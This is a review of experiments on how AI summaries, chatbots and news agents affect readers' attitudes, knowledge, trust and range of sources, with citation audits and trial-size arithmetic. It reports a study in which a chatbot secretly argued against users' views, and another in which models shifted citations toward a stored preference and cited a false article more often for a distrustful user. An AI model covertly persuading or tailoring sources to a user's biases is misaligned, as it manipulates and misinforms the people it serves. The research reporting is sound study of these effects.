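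The table shows how far answers moved toward the summary's stance, in standard deviations. An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.

| Comparison | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude, summary or none | 0.25* | 0.27* |
| Intended behavior, summary or none | 0.09 | 0.21* |
| View of policy, summary or none | 0.04 | 0.23* |
| Attitude, summary at the top or in the middle | 0.10 | 0.17* |

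The attitude effects, almost 0.4 points on the six-point scale, are small by the usual conventions but large for a 100-word summary that contained no new information. People without a summary had the same 12 results and spent about as long on the page, so the shift in attitudes came from the summary's emphasis. This is a pure framing effect, and a check for unsupported claims would not have caught it.

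In the table, warnings seem more persuasive than reassurance, but the differences between the two columns were not statistically significant. The effect of position is also less certain than the effect of having a summary at all. Xu and colleagues planned for about 400 people in each condition, enough to detect an effect of 0.20, but both effects of position on attitudes were smaller. Position made no significant difference to intentions or policy views.

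The study's search task differed from real searches. Participants hadn't chosen the topic, couldn't click on the results, and saw invented web addresses instead of outlets they knew. The summaries were written to be one-sided, which summaries in actual products usually aren't. The typical participant finished the whole study in under five minutes, and nobody asked them again a week later.

### Whether such effects last

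A much longer experiment gives reason for caution about applying these results to daily life. Velez (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of 3,160 participants a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation. The secret arguments had little effect on participants' political views.

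One likely reason is that few people raise a given political topic with a chatbot, so most had little exposure to the arguments. By contrast, a news agent that softens every story about a tax bill will show a regular reader the softened wording repeatedly, even if the reader never asks about taxes. The null result is therefore reassuring about chatbots in ordinary use, but less so about software that handles all of someone's news.

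AI messages can also make beliefs more accurate. Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, asked 1,265 people around the 2024 American election to rate how much they believed true and false political statements. Participants then saw three responses and could change their ratings. In the control group, all three came from other participants. In the other group, one came from a bot that drew on news articles and matched its style to the person. Ratings moved toward the truth by 0.35 points on a five-point scale with the bot and by 0.10 without it.

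The bot's messages also led participants to follow other people with more accurate beliefs. But the researchers had told the bot which statements were true, and a news agent has to work that out for itself. Proma and colleagues warn that a similar bot without such guardrails could spread false beliefs in the same way. They had no group with an unpersonalized bot, so it's unclear how much personalization contributed. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes earlier research in which personalizing political arguments had a small effect compared with changing the model, its training or its rhetorical strategy.

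### Knowledge and trust

Studies of what people learn from AI summaries seem to contradict each other. Karell, Shu and colleagues found that people who read AI-written summaries of historical events scored higher on a knowledge test than people who read experts' blog posts or Wikipedia articles, even when the summaries were politically biased. By contrast, Digital Watch's *Study finds AI summaries can flatten understanding compared with reading sources* describes seven experiments with more than 10,000 people in which those who learned from AI digests later offered fewer concrete facts.

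The results probably differ because the summaries replaced different things. Karell and colleagues compared one finished text with another, and a clear text is easier to remember. In the seven experiments, the summaries replaced searching, opening links and putting the pieces together, which takes more effort and may help people remember more. The gap remained when both groups saw identical facts, and when both used Google but only one got an AI Overview, according to Dataconomy's *Study shows AI summaries kill motivation to check sources* (2025).

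An agent that makes a dense article clearer may therefore help its reader remember the story, while one that replaces an evening of reading about a bond measure may leave the reader with less to say about it. Neither set of experiments tested people's ordinary news reading over several weeks. The finding on biased summaries also shows why developers need more than a recall quiz, since readers can remember a slanted account very well.

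Measuring trust requires similar care, because more trust is good only if the news deserves it. Suppose an agent raises readers' trust in accurate stories from 5 to 6 on a seven-point scale and their trust in inaccurate ones from 3 to 5. Average trust has risen, but the gap has shrunk from 2 points to 1, so readers have become worse at telling accurate stories from inaccurate ones.

*The Rise of AI Search* (2026) cites a large experiment in which adding references to AI search results increased trust even when the references were wrong or invented. In interviews for CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, chatbot users largely assumed that an answer accurately reflected the sources it linked to.

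Behavior can reveal effects that a trust questionnaire misses. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod (2026) had 40 people read news with no notice about AI, a one-line notice or a detailed one. Only the detailed notice lowered trust and subscriptions, but both notices led people to check sources more often, especially the detailed one. A trust questionnaire alone would have shown no effect from the one-line notice. The sample was small, but the result suggests that a one-line label on an edit can encourage readers to check sources without making them distrust the news.

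### Counting the range of news

A list of outlets overstates the range of someone's reading if most of it comes from one of them. The "effective number" of outlets corrects for this. If *pᵢ* is the share of a person's reading that comes from outlet *i*, then

$$N = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

The sum, with its minus sign, is the Shannon entropy, which measures how hard it is to guess where the next article will come from. If someone reads four outlets equally, *N* is 4. If the shares are 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the entropy is 0.7 × 0.357 + 3 × 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.94, and *N* is about 2.6. This reader uses four outlets but gets less variety than someone who divides their time equally among three.

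Another common version divides 1 by the sum of the squared shares. Here that is 1 ÷ 0.52, or about 1.9, which is lower than 2.6 because squaring gives the largest outlet more weight. Both versions are legitimate, but results from studies that use different versions are not comparable.

The range of news that each reader sees can grow while the range across all readers shrinks. In a town of four people who each read a different newspaper, each person has one effective outlet and the town has four. If an agent then gives everyone the same equal mix of two papers, each person's range doubles, but the town's halves. If both papers miss a story about the water supply, nobody in town can tell the others about it.

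Counting outlets can't detect a loss of variety in the text. If four newspapers cover a strike in four ways and one model rewords all four articles in the same calm style, the reader still has four effective outlets but sees much less difference between them. A developer could measure this by comparing how similar the articles are to one another before and after rewording, using the kind of text vectors that TailorMadeTimes used to match facts.

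AI advice seems to make people more alike. Digital Watch reports that in the seven experiments on learning, people who had used AI digests gave more similar advice. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* also found that people's choices converged after they had consulted a model. A measure of range should separate facts from viewpoints, because convergence is welcome when people agree on the correct date of an election but not when they all come to hold one opinion of the candidates.

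The number also doesn't measure quality. If a reader of four good newspapers adds a site that invents quotations and spends equal time on all five, *N* rises from 4 to 5. Ten papers that print the same Associated Press report also count as ten.

### Which outlets AI answers cite

Audits of AI search mostly find that a few outlets get a large share of the citations. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found that 22.8% of the news citations from OpenAI's models went to Reuters and 12.2% to the Associated Press. The 20 most-cited outlets received 67.3% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, 31.9% from Google's and 28.5% from Perplexity's. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), which used questions on politics, health and the environment, also found that ChatGPT's citations were the most concentrated among four systems and Copilot's the least.

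Reuters and AP supply reports to many other outlets, so citing them directly may reduce variety less than it appears from the figures. Whether the range of news counts as narrow also depends on what people would have read otherwise.

*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) compares how often AI systems cite news sites with how many visits those sites already receive, in up to 76 countries. Measured by the sum of squared shares, citations were more concentrated than visits for all five systems in the main data. In the median country, the ratio ranged from 1.23 for Grok to 2.08 for Gemini. Some of this concentration is unavoidable because an answer has room for only a few sources. The questions were also mostly in English and weighted toward the United States.

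The five systems ranked outlets more alike than their shared preference for popular sites would explain. That preference alone would produce a correlation of about 0.26 between two systems' rankings, but the actual correlation was 0.65. If everyone in a town used a different chatbot, their news might therefore be less varied than they think. But Carragher found that a person still gets meaningfully more variety from consulting several systems than from consulting one.

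Citations also varied with the language of the question. In a smaller set of real conversations, 16.7% of citations to a country's own outlets went to state-controlled media when people asked in the national language, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English. Russia and China accounted for most of the difference.

In *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared four language models with three ordinary search engines. They turned 1,901 news events in nine countries into questions and sent 49,207 requests, in English and the local language, with the user's location set to the event's country or to the United States. Their effective number of outlets is based on how often a random outlet from one answer matches a random outlet from another. If they match one time in a hundred, the system has 100 effective outlets. This measures the range across answers, so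 a system that cited ten outlets every time would still score badly if they were always the same ten.

For English questions about a single country, every model drew on fewer effective outlets than the search engines did. In local languages, Grok was consistently broader than the search engines, while GPT-4o mini and Perplexity were narrower. When people asked in their own language from their own country, 41.3% of the outlets they got from search engines were domestic, and the models' shares were 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower. Kerche and colleagues tested small or old models on events from spring 2025, so the numbers may not hold for current products. The method can be repeated cheaply on any of them.

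A narrower set of sources can still be a better one. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that the sites cited in Overviews were more credible than the results on the same page, and that nearly 30% of the cited sites weren't among those results. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found that 37% of the sites it examined appeared only in AI search. Someone who uses both kinds of search and opens the links may therefore see more sources than before. But most people open few links. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), users clicked on a result in 8% of visits to pages with an Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one.

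### What a chatbot remembers about its reader

Many chatbots store facts about their users and add them to later conversations. In April 2026, Columbia's Tow Center reviewed research on this practice in the Columbia Journalism Review. One study examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT held about 80 people and found that 96% had been created without an explicit request from the user. Another study, with 38 people, found that memory made models more likely to mirror users' political values. But the Tow Center knew of no study that had directly tested how personalization affects news and its sources.

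Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, ran such a test in October. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered five questions about the American midterm elections, such as whether fraud was likely to play a role. For each question, every model got the same ten search results, three each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets and one that made a false or conspiratorial claim. For each question and model, only the memory varied, with one of nine short memories or, as a control, none. Hagar ran each combination ten times, producing 3,000 answers.

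| Memory | Main effect on citations |
|---|---|
| The user likes to read a named outlet | That outlet was among the first three citations in 33 to 39 more answers per 100 |
| The user is a Republican | The first three citations moved right, as if one left-leaning source in every five answers had become a right-leaning one |
| The user is a Democrat | Small move to the left, not significant |
| The user is a professor, or a real estate broker | No significant effect |
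| The user distrusts mainstream media and is developing a theory about the election's integrity | A move to the right like the Republican one, and 6.3 more answers per 100 cited the false article |
| The user keeps a houseplant | No detectable effect |

Some of the changes were large. When the memory named a right-leaning outlet, GPT-6 Astra put it among the first three citations in 78% of answers, up from 24%. Claude Opus 5.5 cited the false article in 54% of answers with the distrust memory and 24% without it, while OpenAI's three models never cited it. A citation isn't necessarily an endorsement, since a model may cite a false article to rebut it. The distrust memory also included a theory about the election, so the experiment can't show whether the distrust or the theory made the difference.

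A reader who likes a newspaper may be glad to see it cited more often. But a reader who likes its recipes has not asked the agent to rely on it for election news, and may not know that the preference was saved if the system did so by itself. A loyal agent would ask whether the preference applies to news, and would show in its answer that it had used the preference.

Memory may also reduce the variety of news each reader sees while increasing it across the whole population, if it moves each reader's favorite outlet to the top. Hagar measured what models cite, not what people then read or believe, and tested a purpose-built agent rather than any company's own memory system.

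In 2013, Sean Munson, Stephanie Lee and Paul Resnick tested a browser widget that gave readers the same kind of information about themselves. It showed them the political balance of the news sites they visited, without hiding, reordering or rewording anything. Compared with a control group, people who saw this feedback moved modestly toward more balanced reading. A modern agent could show readers their effective numbers in the same way, and those content with unbalanced reading could ignore them.

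### How many people a trial needs

The smaller an effect, the more people a trial needs to distinguish it from chance. For two equal groups, an effect of *d* standard deviations requires about

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people in each. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real (80% power).

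Detecting the attitude effect of 0.25 in the search experiment would take about 250 people per group. The five feed rankers reduced polarization by 0.027, and detecting an effect that small would take about 21,500 people per group, or 43,000 in all. Few researchers can afford to recruit that many, but there are two ways to reduce the number needed.

A baseline survey lets researchers compare people's answers with their own earlier ones. If the answers before and after have a correlation of *r*, the number of participants needed falls to 1 − *r*² of the number needed without a baseline. Feelings about political parties change slowly, so *r* can be high. A baseline helps less with news quizzes, because the questions have to change with the news, which makes scores harder to predict from an earlier quiz.

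Researchers can also pool groups. If they test five versions of an agent, they can compare everyone who got any version with the control group, as Stray and colleagues did with their rankers. The table gives the numbers for an effect of 0.027, assuming groups of equal size.

| Design | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One version and a control, no baseline | 21,500 | 43,000 |
| The same, with a baseline correlation of 0.8 | 7,750 | 15,500 |
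| The same, with a correlation of 0.9 | 4,100 | 8,200 |
| Five versions, each compared with one control, correlation of 0.9 | 4,100 | 24,500 |
| Five versions pooled, correlation of 0.9 | 2,450 | 14,700 |

Pooling shows only whether the versions work on average. If one reduces hostility and another increases it, the effects may cancel out, and the trial will still be too small to show which version had which effect.

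A trial also needs more participants when fewer of them use the agent. If only half ever turn it on, the average effect is halved and the trial needs four times as many people. Dropouts can do more damage, because people who dislike the agent are the most likely to uninstall it. Agarwal and Sen sent all of a third group's searches to Google's conversational AI Mode. So many people in that group left or found a way around AI Mode that the researchers treat its results as exploratory.

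A developer also has to decide how small an effect is worth detecting. A change of 0.027 would mean almost nothing to one reader, but it might matter in a browser with a billion users, and the browser's maker could easily run a trial large enough to detect it.

### What simulated readers can replace

Simulated readers cost much less than people. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini play 13,835 users of X, each with an age, gender and education. In each of 20 rounds, a simulated user saw 40 posts and could like, comment, repost or follow. Without changes to the feed, these users reacted to news 0.027 times per round. This rose to 0.227 with two added news posts, 0.363 with four, and 1.618 with two placed at or near the top.

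Adding news had an effect in the same direction as in an experiment with people, and of similar size relative to the amount of news added. But that experiment measured watching news rather than reacting to posts. The researchers made no such comparison for moving posts to the top, which had by far the largest effect. They also left out simulated users who never reacted to posts, although many real people read the news without ever reacting to it.

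Li and colleagues sensibly recommend such simulations for narrowing down designs before a trial with people. Simulated readers can also expose software faults, such as a filter that empties the feed. They can't show what people learn, whether people would notice an edit, or how people would judge an article after months of using an agent. As the headline experiments showed, simulations can predict benefits that real readers don't experience.

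Simulated answers also tend to vary less than people's, which makes them a poor basis for planning a trial. If their standard deviation is 70% of that of people's answers, a developer who relies on it will recruit only about half as many people as the trial needs.

### Established, null and untested effects

| Effect | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| A one-sided AI summary moves attitudes within minutes | Established for four health topics |
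| AI Overviews reduce clicks to other websites | Established in a randomized trial |
| A stored preference changes which outlets a model cites | Established for six models |
| Removing hostile posts from view, or reranking a feed, reduces dislike of the other party | Small effects, not all of which survive strict correction |
| AI summaries help people remember facts | Yes compared with other finished texts, no compared with their own searching |
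| AI answers draw on fewer outlets | Usually, though not for every model and language |
| Hiding AI Overviews changes satisfaction | Null |
| Secret persuasion by a chatbot changes political views over eight weeks | Little effect |
| Tone and slant sliders change polarization or news knowledge | Null after ten days |

A null result rules out only effects larger than the trial could detect, and only over the time the trial lasted.

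The biggest gaps in this research concern agents that rewrite the news, since these change it the most. None of these studies followed users of a rewriting agent for more than three weeks, tested whether those users become worse at judging unedited news, or measured how the range of news accounts changes when a whole population reads one model's wording. None compared readers who wrote their own filtering rules with readers who had the same rules imposed on them.

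One trial could address several of these gaps. Researchers could give half the participants an agent for six months, let them choose its settings, record what both groups read, and then switch the agent off. Everyone would then read the same articles, unedited by the agent and some with planted faults, and describe the events and anything that seemed wrong. The trial would need about 1,570 people in each group at the end to detect a 0.1 standard deviation loss of judgment, and fewer if they had taken a similar test at the start.
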